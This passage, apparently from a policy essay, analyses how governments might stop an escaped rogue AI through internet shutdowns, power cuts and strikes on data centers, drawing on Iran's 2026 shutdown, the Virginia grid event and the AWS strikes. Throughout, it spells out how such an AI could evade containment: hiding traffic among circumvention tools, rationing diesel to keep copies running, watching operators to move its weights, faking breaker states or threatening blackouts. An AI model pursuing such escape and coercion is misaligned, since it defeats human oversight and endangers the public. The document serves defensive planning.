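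Iran is the best-documented case. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that two organizations have provided the country's main international gateways for decades, and that one of them, the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, now carries most traffic in and out. The authorities cut the country off for more than two weeks in January 2026 and again after the US and Israeli attacks of February 28. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that the second blackout lasted 88 days.

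*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) combined daily scans of Iranian machines, routing records and tests from five cities abroad. Before the shutdowns, about 935,000 machines were normally visible from outside Iran. During the second shutdown, the number fell to around 10,000, and only about 4,000 of those responded on the worst day. Phone companies, internet providers and state networks all disappeared together, which suggests that the authorities cut them off centrally.

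The gateway company did this by discarding traffic while leaving 80% to 88% of Iran's main address blocks on the world's routing tables, so someone watching only BGP would have noticed little. After service returned, the scans showed about 3.6 times as many machines as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the extra machines did not exist and that equipment at the gateway was producing false replies. Anyone trying to contain a rogue AI would need to know whether a shutdown had worked, and a single kind of measurement could easily give the wrong answer.

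Iran's gateway also had gaps. Some of the machines that stayed reachable belonged to mobile networks and the state, which may have kept them open deliberately. Others, including those of the Iranian cloud company ArvanCloud, connected through foreign carriers and bypassed the gateway.

Small amounts of data still left Iran during the shutdown. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20% of its usual level near the start to over 75% by the end, while total internet traffic stayed below 1%. The figures do not show who made the transactions or how reliable their connections were. But a Bitcoin transaction uses very little data, as would a message between two copies of an AI, and the increase suggests that people found more ways around the shutdown over the weeks.

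Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice president, later criticized the restrictions. In September, Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* quoted him as saying that widespread use of tools to bypass the blocks had weakened the state's control over online security. A long global shutdown would push millions of people toward the same tools, and a rogue AI could hide its traffic among theirs.

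All these measurements concern connections between Iran and the outside world. Iran's shutdown was exceptionally long and strict, but it was largely limited to those connections. Iran built its National Information Network to keep domestic services running when international connections are cut. Two copies of an AI, one in Tehran and one in Isfahan, might have been able to communicate through it for the whole three months.

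Service can return quickly when the authorities allow it, though perhaps not for long. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, saw some Iranian traffic return on January 21 and vanish again just over a day later. When the second shutdown eased on May 26, 91.6% of Cloudflare's web requests from Iran came from Tehran. Traffic later rose to as much as 90% of its earlier level before settling at about 59%, according to IT Brief UK. A month after the reopening, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that users found the internet slower and that Instagram and TikTok were still very hard to reach.

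### Why a global shutdown is harder than a national one

In these cases, a government gave orders to companies that it owned, licensed or could punish. Cloudflare reports that Uganda's regulator told mobile operators to cut off service before the January 2026 presidential election. Some governments do this routinely. Sudan had ten outages between April 13 and 23, 2026, all linked to school exams.

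The US government cannot force a carrier in India to shut down, and even at home it has no single gateway like Iran's. It is also unclear whether American law allows the government to order carriers to shut down. Vermeer suggests that coercing all the American Tier 1 companies might isolate the United States from the rest of the world, but the cloud providers' own cables would probably have to be disconnected as well.

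A more realistic way to shut down the global internet would be for many governments to close their borders to internet traffic at the same time. Each has the authority to do so, and some have done it many times. A rogue AI's copies in different countries would then struggle to reach one another, but copies within the same country could still cooperate. Most of the machines that could run a large AI are in the United States and would still share one national network, so the US government would have to break up that network too.

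### Defenders would lose the same network

Accidental outages show that a network failure can hinder the people trying to fix it. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours, which Vox attributes to a BGP error. The company's engineers lost many of their internal tools, and some had trouble entering the buildings where they needed to work. In July 2022, an outage at the Canadian carrier Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. Its engineers managed the equipment through the network that had failed, so they needed about 14 hours to identify the cause.

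Vermeer acknowledges that if the internet were shut down, people would have to coordinate the AI's eradication without it. Technicians would have to find infected machines, compare notes and send out software fixes without email or video calls. A hunter AI would have trouble too, since it would need the network to reach infected machines. Governments could prepare separate radio and satellite systems for essential staff, but these would serve only a small fraction of the people involved, and a capable AI might get into them too.

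Another accident casts doubt on whether any single backbone company could stop the internet. In August 2020, a fault at the American carrier CenturyLink, since renamed Lumen, disrupted one of the largest Tier 1 networks for about five hours. CenturyLink continued to announce routes that its customers were trying to withdraw, which made it hard for them to escape the disruption by switching carriers. Even so, global internet traffic fell by only about 3.5%.

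The cost of a worldwide shutdown is very uncertain. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day, about 3% of the country's daily economic output. The same share of the world economy today would be roughly $10 billion a day. The true cost would almost certainly be much higher. The OECD counted only lost telecommunications and internet services, not losses in businesses such as call centers and tourism, and far more of the economy now depends on the internet.

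The harm would also grow with time as businesses ran out of cash and supplies, and a long outage would kill people. *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (Miller, 2026) describes severe damage to jobs and investment in Iran's digital economy. The article appeared in an opposition outlet, but the damage is easy to believe after almost three months offline.

A global shutdown would cost billions of dollars a day. It would slow the AI's spread and weaken its coordination, but every existing copy would still be running when the network came back. A shutdown therefore makes sense only if people can use the delay to remove those copies and can work without the network better than the AI can.

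### Partial disconnection

A government could instead disconnect one country, one industry or one group of data centers. This would do much less harm, so leaders could order it on weaker evidence.

Disconnecting a country makes sense early on, if most known copies of the AI are there and the government cooperates. Iran's experience suggests that a country with a central gateway could lose nearly all of its outside connections within a day. A country with many international cables and private links would take longer to disconnect. Either way, disconnection would fail if even one copy had already left. Outsiders trying to cut off an unwilling country would also have to deal with its satellite links and its connections through friendlier neighbors.

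Disconnecting an industry from the internet protects likely targets without anyone having to find the AI. Power companies, hospitals and banks could close their outside connections and operate on internal networks for a while. They would need to practice beforehand, since many depend on cloud services they would lose. Disconnecting would do nothing about an AI already inside their networks.

Disconnecting data centers would target the AI's main supply of powerful chips. The five largest owners could cut their sites' outside connections while leaving phone networks, home broadband and most local services alone. Copies of the AI inside those sites would keep running, but without outside connections. Everyone else's chips would stay online unless their owners disconnected them too. Even this narrower shutdown would be very disruptive, because many businesses and government agencies would lose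 the cloud services they depend on.

A government could also block everything except connections on an approved list, so that hospitals could still reach their suppliers and emergency teams could talk to one another. Cloudflare thought that Iran might have used such a list. A rogue AI could still get through by taking over an approved machine, so the list would have to be short, and someone would have to check the machines on it before the emergency.

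## Cutting off electricity

Cutting the power could stop copies that keep running after an internet shutdown, though it would not erase stored copies. The main difficulty is that engineers design data centers to keep working when the grid fails, so a data center may run for days after it is disconnected.

### Who can switch off what

Engineers disconnect a circuit by opening a breaker, a large switch that they can operate on site or from a control room. Who controls the right breakers depends on how much of the grid people want to turn off.

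| Scale | Who can open the circuit | How quickly | Who else loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center | Its operator, or the utility that supplies it | Minutes after the order | The site's other customers, and neighbors on the same line |
| A region | Utilities, usually on the instructions of a regional grid operator | Minutes to an hour or so | Every home, business and water pump on the disconnected lines |
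| A national grid | One transmission company in some countries, many companies in the United States | Probably hours if done in an orderly way, seconds if the grid collapses | Almost everyone without backup power |

At a single data center, the operator can switch off everything, including the batteries and generators. The utility can only cut the supply from outside, and at a large site it often has to disconnect several supply lines. It cannot switch off batteries, generators or any other equipment on the customer's side of the meter. These limits matter because officials would turn to the utility only if the operator had refused or could not be reached.

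Grid operators can black out part of a region quickly, but doing so can cause serious harm. In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants in Texas, and the grid operator told utilities to cut as much as 20 gigawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold.

No one can cut power to the whole United States with a single switch. The mainland has three main grids with only weak links between them, and many companies run each of the two larger ones. A national blackout would require all of these companies to follow the same order, or a failure large enough to bring the grids down without their consent.

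### Batteries, diesel and private power plants

When the grid voltage drops, a data center's batteries take over within a fraction of a second. They usually last only a few minutes at full load, but diesel generators start automatically and can replace them in about a minute. Operators commonly store enough diesel to run the generators for one to three days and arrange for tanker trucks to bring more.

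A site that uses 100 megawatts and stores 336,000 gallons of diesel can run on its generators for 48 hours. Large generators burn about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, or 7,000 gallons an hour for the whole site. After that, the site needs an 8,000-gallon tanker truck every 69 minutes. Police could stop the trucks quite easily, so it seems a blockade would shut the site down in two days.

But the AI does not have to keep the whole site running. If it controls the site's software, it can save fuel by shutting down everyone else's work and most of its own. The table uses the earlier figure of 22 kilowatts for one copy running on 20 chips.

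| Load kept running | Copies it supports | Diesel per hour | Time until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 4,500 | 7,000 gallons | 2 days |
| 25 megawatts | 1,100 | 1,750 gallons | 8 days |
| 10 megawatts | 450 | 700 gallons | 20 days |
| 1 megawatt | 45 | 70 gallons | 200 days |

The bottom row is optimistic for the AI. Generators waste fuel at low load and need fresh oil and filters after a few hundred hours. Each one often has its own tank, so someone would have to pump fuel between tanks or run the generators in turn. Even if these problems cut the time by three quarters, 45 copies could still run for seven weeks. A blockade would remove most of the AI's computing power quickly but could take a very long time to remove all of it.

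The equipment may also be less reliable than its owners expect. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that AI work makes power demand swing much more than ordinary computing does. Amber Villegas-Williamson of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, compares the effect to over-revving a car engine. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists batteries, generators and cooling units among the equipment that wears out early. Some backup systems would therefore probably fail during a long power cut, but nobody could know in advance which ones.

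Some new data centers do not use the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data center that Amazon is developing in West Texas, and another of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with Chevron 30 miles away. The Amazon site could power almost 7 million H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each, or about a third of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The owners may never build it at that size, but gas turbines already run beside xAI's data center in Memphis, which The Atlantic covers in *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026).

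A utility can't cut the power to an off-grid site. Officials would have to go to the power plant's operator or to the pipeline company that supplies its gas, and the laws on gas supply differ from those on electricity. But gas is hard to store in large amounts, so closing the supply valve could stop the turbines much sooner than a grid cut would stop a site with full diesel tanks, if the off-grid site had no second fuel. A few large off-grid data centers might be easier to turn off than ordinary ones, provided someone had worked out beforehand whom to call.

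### Data centers that lost the grid and kept running

The best evidence about backup power comes from northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. On July 22, 2026, a wire pulled out of its connector on a high-voltage line there. The local utility, Dominion, suspects that badly tightened bolts had let the connector overheat. Protective equipment isolated the line within about a twentieth of a second, as it should, then tried several times to switch it back on, causing another disturbance each time.

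*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a joint presentation with Dominion, gives the timeline. The line failed at 7:56 a.m. Within about half a minute, data centers using 2,970 megawatts had switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused data centers using another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid about a minute later. These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the official total of about 3,800 megawatts.

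*The Grid Just Told Data Centers It Might Pull the Plug* (Scott) repeats the lower total from early reports, 3.1 gigawatts, which was already twice the previous record. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, later published the higher number and said the event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago.

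Two smaller cases, each of about 1,500 megawatts, had occurred in the same area on July 10, 2024 and February 17, 2025. In the 2024 case, a failed lightning arrester caused six faults in less than a minute and a half. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, investigated and found that some data centers counted the disturbances and switched to backup power after the third one within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect them by hand. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treats that investigation as a warning that the industry had two years to act on.

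In these events, the data centers left the grid to protect their own equipment, not because anyone was trying to stop a computer, and in 2026 the owners moved them back within half an hour. The events therefore show that the switch to backup power works on a very large scale, but they are little evidence of whether the generators could run for a week. A rogue AI in one of those buildings would have kept running through the morning of July 22.

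Governments already rely on being able to take data centers off the grid when electricity is short. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the department asked East Coast data centers to switch to backup generators in July, to leave more grid power for air conditioning. PJM warned large customers on the evening of July 2 that they might have to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization, but it never gave the order. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal emergency order authorized a similar step in October. All of these measures take a data center off the grid but keep its computers running on backup generators, so they would be useless against an AI.

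According to Scott, PJM also planned to cut off data centers of 50 megawatts or more during shortages from June 2027, usually with 30 minutes' to a few days' warning. That plan may not go ahead, since Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* that in October 2026 federal regulators rejected a proposal to make data centers bear more of the burden in shortages. Regular cuts would at least give grid operators practice at disconnecting particular sites and show them which ones keep running.

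### The danger to the grid

A power grid stores very little energy, so power plants have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. In North America, the generators turn in step to produce current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. Waters (2026) calls this frequency the grid's "heartbeat" in *How AI's Demand for Electricity Challenges the Bulk Power System*. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators meet less resistance and speed up. The voltage also rises, because lines that carry less power lose less voltage and the equipment that supports the voltage is still switched on.

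On July 22, PJM's total load fell by 3.8% in about a minute, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, while grid operators normally keep it within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits after nine minutes. If the frequency or voltage rises much further, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the grid can swing within seconds from too much electricity to too little.

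Cutting off every data center in northern Virginia at once would cause a bigger shock. Dominion says its two main clusters there have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. Together that is 1.7 times the load that moved in July, though the clusters may not peak at the same time. Disconnecting the sites in blocks and turning down power plants to match would be much safer, but it might take an hour, and more people would have to know beforehand. An AI watching the operators' messages could use the warning to send its weights elsewhere.

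Repair crews could also be killed if they assume that a line is dead because the utility has disconnected it, when a site with its own generators is still connected at the other end. During the July event, one data center fed electricity back into the damaged line three times.

Proposed rules are meant to keep data centers connected to the grid. After the July event, PJM's operations director, David Souder, called such mass disconnections "unsustainable," and PJM (2026) proposed that large sites should stay connected through brief faults. In November, PJM and NERC each sent proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. These rules should make accidents like July's rarer, but they would not remove the generators.

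NERC's draft rules could still help with a rogue AI by creating a list of computing site owners and operators to call. According to Wharton's summary, they would have to register if their site used at least 50 megawatts and had a high-voltage connection. But a site just below that threshold could power more than 2,200 copies of an AI at 22 kilowatts each. The list would cover the largest sites, which Epoch AI can already find in satellite images, but miss many of the places where an AI might prefer to hide.

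### What US officials can lawfully order

Colgan and colleagues considered what would happen if the US government concluded tomorrow that cutting the power was the only way left to stop an escaped AI. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. If private companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop." Heatmap News traces the problem to the purpose of the existing rules, whose drafters never expected computing in one building to endanger people thousands of miles away and require an urgent disconnection.

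Federal emergency powers over electricity mostly serve to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the department used it in May 2025 to stop a Michigan utility from retiring a coal plant of about 1,500 megawatts, and presents this as part of a shift of power over the grid from expert agencies to the president. A president might also try to stretch the law to cut off power to a data center, but a utility's lawyers would have good reason to ask for clearer legal authority first.

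Another part of the same law covers "grid security emergencies," which include cyberattacks that threaten the grid. It might apply to an AI that is breaking into power companies, but it fits much less well if the AI is attacking hospitals or banks, even if the attack is just as deadly.

Colgan and colleagues list five ways a shutdown order could fail and highlight three in their summary. Officials may not be able to find the building running the AI. Backup power may keep the building running after they cut the grid connection, as it did in Virginia. The people involved may not know who has the authority to give the order or who has to obey it. Of these three problems, Congress could fix only the legal one by itself.

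Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals mainly settle who should decide to stop an AI and leave open how to carry out the decision. The German broadcaster DW describes a kill switch, promoted by the US congressman Ted Lieu, that would have the AI company disable or slow down its own systems. This is a sensible first step against an ordinary malfunction, but it does not help if the company refuses or if the AI has fooled the company's monitoring.

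Colgan and colleagues limit their case for a power cut to a moderately dangerous AI on known hardware, partly because people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. This seems right, and it limits how far their main finding applies to the worst cases. A president facing human extinction would not wait for a judge, and utility staff probably wouldn't either. But backup generators would still have diesel, and copies in other countries would still be out of reach.

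If officials can find the building and have a court order, they can usually send police and an electrician inside to switch off everything, including the batteries and generators. Having the utility cut the supply then saves little more than the time it takes to get inside. It is more useful if the building is too dangerous to enter or if there are many buildings and not enough electricians. Either way, officials would need to cut the site's network connections first, because otherwise the AI could spend two days on backup power copying itself to other sites.

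To prepare, governments could require a hand-operated shutoff as a condition of every large grid connection. The shutoff would disconnect the site's batteries and generators as well as the grid supply, and inspectors could test it each year. For off-grid sites, officials would have to attach the same condition to the building permit or the permit for the turbines.

### Blacking out a whole country

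A national blackout would make sense only if people knew that an AI was running in a country but could not find it. The blackout would immediately stop many copies without anyone having to locate them, including those on racks of chips in offices or rented warehouses without backup power and those on home computers other than laptops. But copies in the data centers with the best generators, which also have the most chips, would keep running.

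Afterward, engineers would have to restart the grid, which is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start. A coal plant has to run pumps, fans and fuel mills before it can generate anything. Nuclear plants need outside power for normal operation and rely on diesel generators to cool their reactors if they lose it. Restarting a completely dead grid without outside electricity is called a black start.

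Restarting the grid begins with a few plants that can start without power from it. These are usually hydroelectric dams, where opening a gate is almost enough, or gas turbines with a small diesel engine to turn them. Engineers use one of these plants to energize a line to a larger plant and start it. They then connect customers in small blocks, because each new block slows the generators and too large a block will stall them. Several of these islands of power grow separately. Engineers join two islands when their frequencies and voltages match, and repeat this until the whole grid is running. A mistake can black out an island and force its engineers to start over.

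The most useful recent example is the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025. At 12:33 p.m. mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, which affected more than 50 million people. A European expert panel traced the collapse to rising voltage. The grid's voltage and frequency had swung in the half hour beforehand, and the steps operators took to calm the swings also pushed the voltage up. Plants that were supposed to hold the voltage down did not do enough. Some generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, which raised it further, so others disconnected too. The grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large losses.

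Portugal restored its transmission grid after about 12 hours and Spain after about 15 and a half. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as candle fires, fumes from home generators and failed medical equipment. Spain's main business federation estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of the country's annual output.

This was a fairly good result, but it depended on conditions that a deliberate blackout might not offer. The equipment was undamaged, the weather was mild, and nobody was trying to interfere. The grids of France and Morocco were still running, so Spanish engineers could draw on both as well as on their own dams.

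The blackout was also much too short to stop an AI. Data centers in Spain generally kept running on generators, and power returned long before a two-day fuel supply would have run out. A blackout would have to last four times as long as Portugal's to use up the fuel at the 100-megawatt site in the example above, even if the AI did nothing to conserve it.

A paper by the research group GovAI, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, calculates that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, or $143 per person per day. At that rate, a week-long blackout affecting all 340 million Americans would cost about $340 billion. The Spanish estimate is roughly half that rate, so the order of magnitude is plausible for a short blackout. The rate is probably too low for a long blackout, especially one lasting months,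 because people would start to run out of water, medicine and fuel.

To outlast an AI that had full generator fuel tanks and took no precautions, the US government would have to cut off the country's electricity for two days, which would cause about $100 billion of damage and many deaths. If the AI had cut its power use to a megawatt at a few well-supplied sites, the government would have to keep the power off for weeks or months, and people would give up before the AI ran out of fuel.

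A black start has one advantage for the defenders, which is that engineers reconnect customers in blocks and can restore power to hospitals and water systems early while leaving data centers disconnected. Search teams could also look for sites that had power when everyone around them did not. Both would be easier if the blackout covered a region rather than a whole country, since the searchers could live and work somewhere that still had power.

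### If the AI can control the grid

All of this assumes that operators can still control the grid. They open and close most large breakers remotely, using software that also shows voltages and power flows. An AI with access to that software could close a breaker that people had just opened, or show it as open when it was not. It could also black out a city and threaten to do so again unless people left its data centers alone.

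A cyberattack can cut off part of a country's electricity. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within about six hours by sending staff to the substations to work the switches by hand. Staff could also cut an AI's electricity by hand, without any software, but this would need a trained crew at each substation, and a large country has thousands.

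GovAI notes that the $100 billion blackout in its estimate would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. GovAI was studying people who use AI as a weapon, so the comparison does not show what a highly capable AI could do on its own. But it does suggest that a general ability to break into computers is not enough to cause such a blackout, since an attacker would also have to keep thousands of engineers from restarting a huge and varied system.

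An AI also has a reason to leave the grid alone while it depends on the grid for power, but it loses that reason once people start cutting its electricity. It would then benefit from keeping its own sites powered and delaying the restart in places where people were hunting for it. Black-start equipment should therefore work by hand and without a network connection, and engineers should practice using it that way.

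### If many countries go dark together

Cutting off electricity could come close to global reach only through a simultaneous blackout in many countries. In principle, this would stop every copy without backup power at the same moment, so none of those copies could restart the others. But one surviving site with backup power and a satellite link is enough for the AI to start spreading again.

The restart would also be much harder than Spain's. Most of continental Europe shares one grid, and after a collapse in one country, its neighbors normally supply the first electricity. If every country is dark, each has to rely on its own black-start plants. Switzerland and Austria, with their many dams, would probably manage this sooner than the Netherlands, which has almost none. No country could borrow its neighbors' repair crews or mobile generators, because the neighbors would need them too. Nobody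 has restarted a whole continent's grid this way, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess.

Engineers could reduce the danger by deliberately splitting the grid into separate islands before shutting any of it down. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026) studies this approach, known as power islanding, as a defense against blackouts that spread from one area to the next. If each island could balance its own supply and demand, a government could cut power to the one with the suspect data centers and keep the others running. The other islands could then supply the electricity to restart it. Most grids were not designed to split along such lines, and preparing them would take years.

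Some governments would refuse to take part, and they would have a strong case. A country with few AI chips would suffer deaths and economic damage while doing little to stop the AI. But the AI could keep running in any country that left its power on, and that country's chips would become more valuable to the AI as other countries cut their power.

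## Destroying data centers

If a country will not switch off data centers that a rogue AI is using, other governments could try to destroy them. Diesel generators cannot keep a destroyed building running, and any copies of the AI stored there are lost with it. Until recently, people discussed such attacks mainly as a way to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf. The attacks gave the first real evidence of what happens when someone bombs a cloud company, although Iran was not trying to stop an AI.

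### Proposals to strike before an AI spreads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned for more than twenty years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, used burning all the world's graphics processors (GPUs) as an example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) of a "pivotal act," a step drastic enough to keep anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He did not recommend it, and he imagined an obedient AI carrying it out. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that preventing further AIs might take a great deal of coordination, which a sufficiently intelligent AI could probably manage. The only version of the idea that reaches every chip therefore assumes that people already have a very powerful AI that obeys them.

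In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023), Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the closure of all large GPU clusters, and the tracking of every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a conventional strike, which the countries in the agreement should threaten openly in advance and carry out even if the target country had nuclear weapons.

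Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether this could be worth the risk. One accepted that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thought catastrophe almost certain, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. That objection is serious because most countries with many AI chips have nuclear weapons or are close partners of a country that does.

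In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on the threat of attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

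Under MAIM, a country that raced to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would fear being dominated if the project succeeded, and dying with everyone else if its builders lost control. They could start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then to physical attacks, and finally to a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect the earlier steps to be enough.

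Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step should trigger a response. Rivals may not be able to see how far a project has come. The attacked country could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere. It could also retaliate, so both sides would know that a threat to strike might be a bluff.

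Commenters on the critique accept that nuclear deterrence is more stable but argue that Wildeford and Delaney exaggerate the difficulties. Governments could agree that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research crosses a red line. Such a project would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could also deliberately keep their projects vulnerable to one another by concentrating chips in a few places and leaving the buildings unfortified.

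These replies are fairly convincing for a giant training project, which needs tens of thousands of chips in one place and is hard to hide. Even then, destroying chips mostly just causes a delay. In simulations, attacks on American and Chinese computing power set the attacked country back by only about one to five years, because factories keep making new chips and the government can give the surviving ones to its leading AI developer.

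### What is left of these ideas after an AI has spread

Yudkowsky and Hendrycks et al. want to stop an AI before it spreads, while it still depends on a large site that spies or satellites can find. The replies to Wildeford and Delaney fail after it has spread, because the AI's chips are no longer concentrated and nobody can ask the AI to leave its hiding places unfortified.

Deterrence works on governments, not on a rogue AI, but a government might close its own data centers if it believed that others would otherwise bomb them. The threat would have to be credible, which Wildeford and Delaney question. It might be somewhat more credible after an AI had begun killing people than during a gradual race, because the attacker could point to actual harm.

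Some of the preparations would still be useful. If governments had tracked every GPU sold, as Yudkowsky proposed, search teams would have a list of places to look. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, which would reduce the number of people killed in an attack. They also mention joint off-switches that would let several countries shut down a project together, which would be much better than bombs if they worked.

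But Hendrycks and colleagues also count stealing a rival's weights as a covert attack. This form of sabotage would make things worse if the weights belonged to a rogue AI, because the thieves would bring home another stored copy. One reply to the critique defends such theft on the ground that it narrows the gap between countries.

### The strikes on Amazon

In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military.

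Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several separate sites, called "availability zones," that are meant to back one another up. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, reports that the attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region and impaired one in Bahrain. Rented servers, file storage and databases failed, as did services that ran on them, including those of three large banks in the UAE, two payment companies, and Careem, an app that millions of people use for rides and food deliveries.

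The backups failed because AWS had designed them for accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires were independent, two or more zones would burn in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. But someone who attacks one zone will probably attack the others too. AWS later said that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and was more than its redundancy could withstand.

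Much of the damage came from the aftermath. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Iran also struck again, and a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. According to *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware), AWS expected in the spring that repairs in the UAE would take several months, and a chip shortage might slow them down.

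That estimate proved too optimistic. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site after the drone attacks, and that Iranian state media called it "destroyed."

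A few drones, one of which missed, were enough to put data centers out of action for most of a year and permanently destroy stored data. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to stop a rogue AI, because its stored copies would be just as vulnerable if it had kept them all in those buildings.

But AWS had told customers to move their work to other regions and restore their data from remote backups. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most had done so. A rogue AI with a stored copy in another country could do the same. It might even find this easier than a bank would, because it could ignore laws about where data must be kept. Christian explains that laws in the region require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data within the country, so they had to wait for local repairs while less regulated customers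 left. The AI's main difficulty would be finding spare chips, which are scarce.

After Iran's strikes in the UAE, AWS said that its region there could no longer reliably support customers but that some work continued to run normally. An AI could use a data center that fails every few hours, even though a bank could not. People would therefore have to inspect a bombed site, or destroy much more of it than Iran did, before assuming that no copy of the AI was running there.

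### The number of sites

Vermeer sets physical strikes aside as hard to scale up but gives no figures. Based on Epoch AI's data, air strikes that destroyed all 86 sites it has mapped would leave 56% of the world's AI computing power, or about 11.2 million H100-equivalents. At 20 chips per copy, that is enough for 560,000 copies of the AI, nearly twice as many as would remain if the five largest owners switched off their chips.

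The remaining chips would be much harder to destroy because they are in smaller data centers. A 10-megawatt data center holds about 9,000 H100-equivalents, at 1.1 kilowatts each. If all the remaining chips were in buildings of that size, there would be about 1,200 more targets. If they were in 1-megawatt buildings, there would be about 12,000, many of them in ordinary business districts and some known only to their owners. The real mix is unknown, but each move to smaller sites would require more attacks and kill more bystanders while destroying less computing power.

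The AI would also have time to react. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers went on for weeks. An AI the size of Kimi K3 could send its weights to another site in 21 minutes over a fast data center link, so it might escape after the first explosion unless people had already cut the network. Destroying sites one at a time could therefore spread the AI more widely.

The case for bombing a site depends on who controls it and where it is:

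| Type of site | How easy it is to find | What destruction would add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large site with a cooperative owner | Easy | Very little, since the owner can switch it off and wipe the disks | Needless damage |
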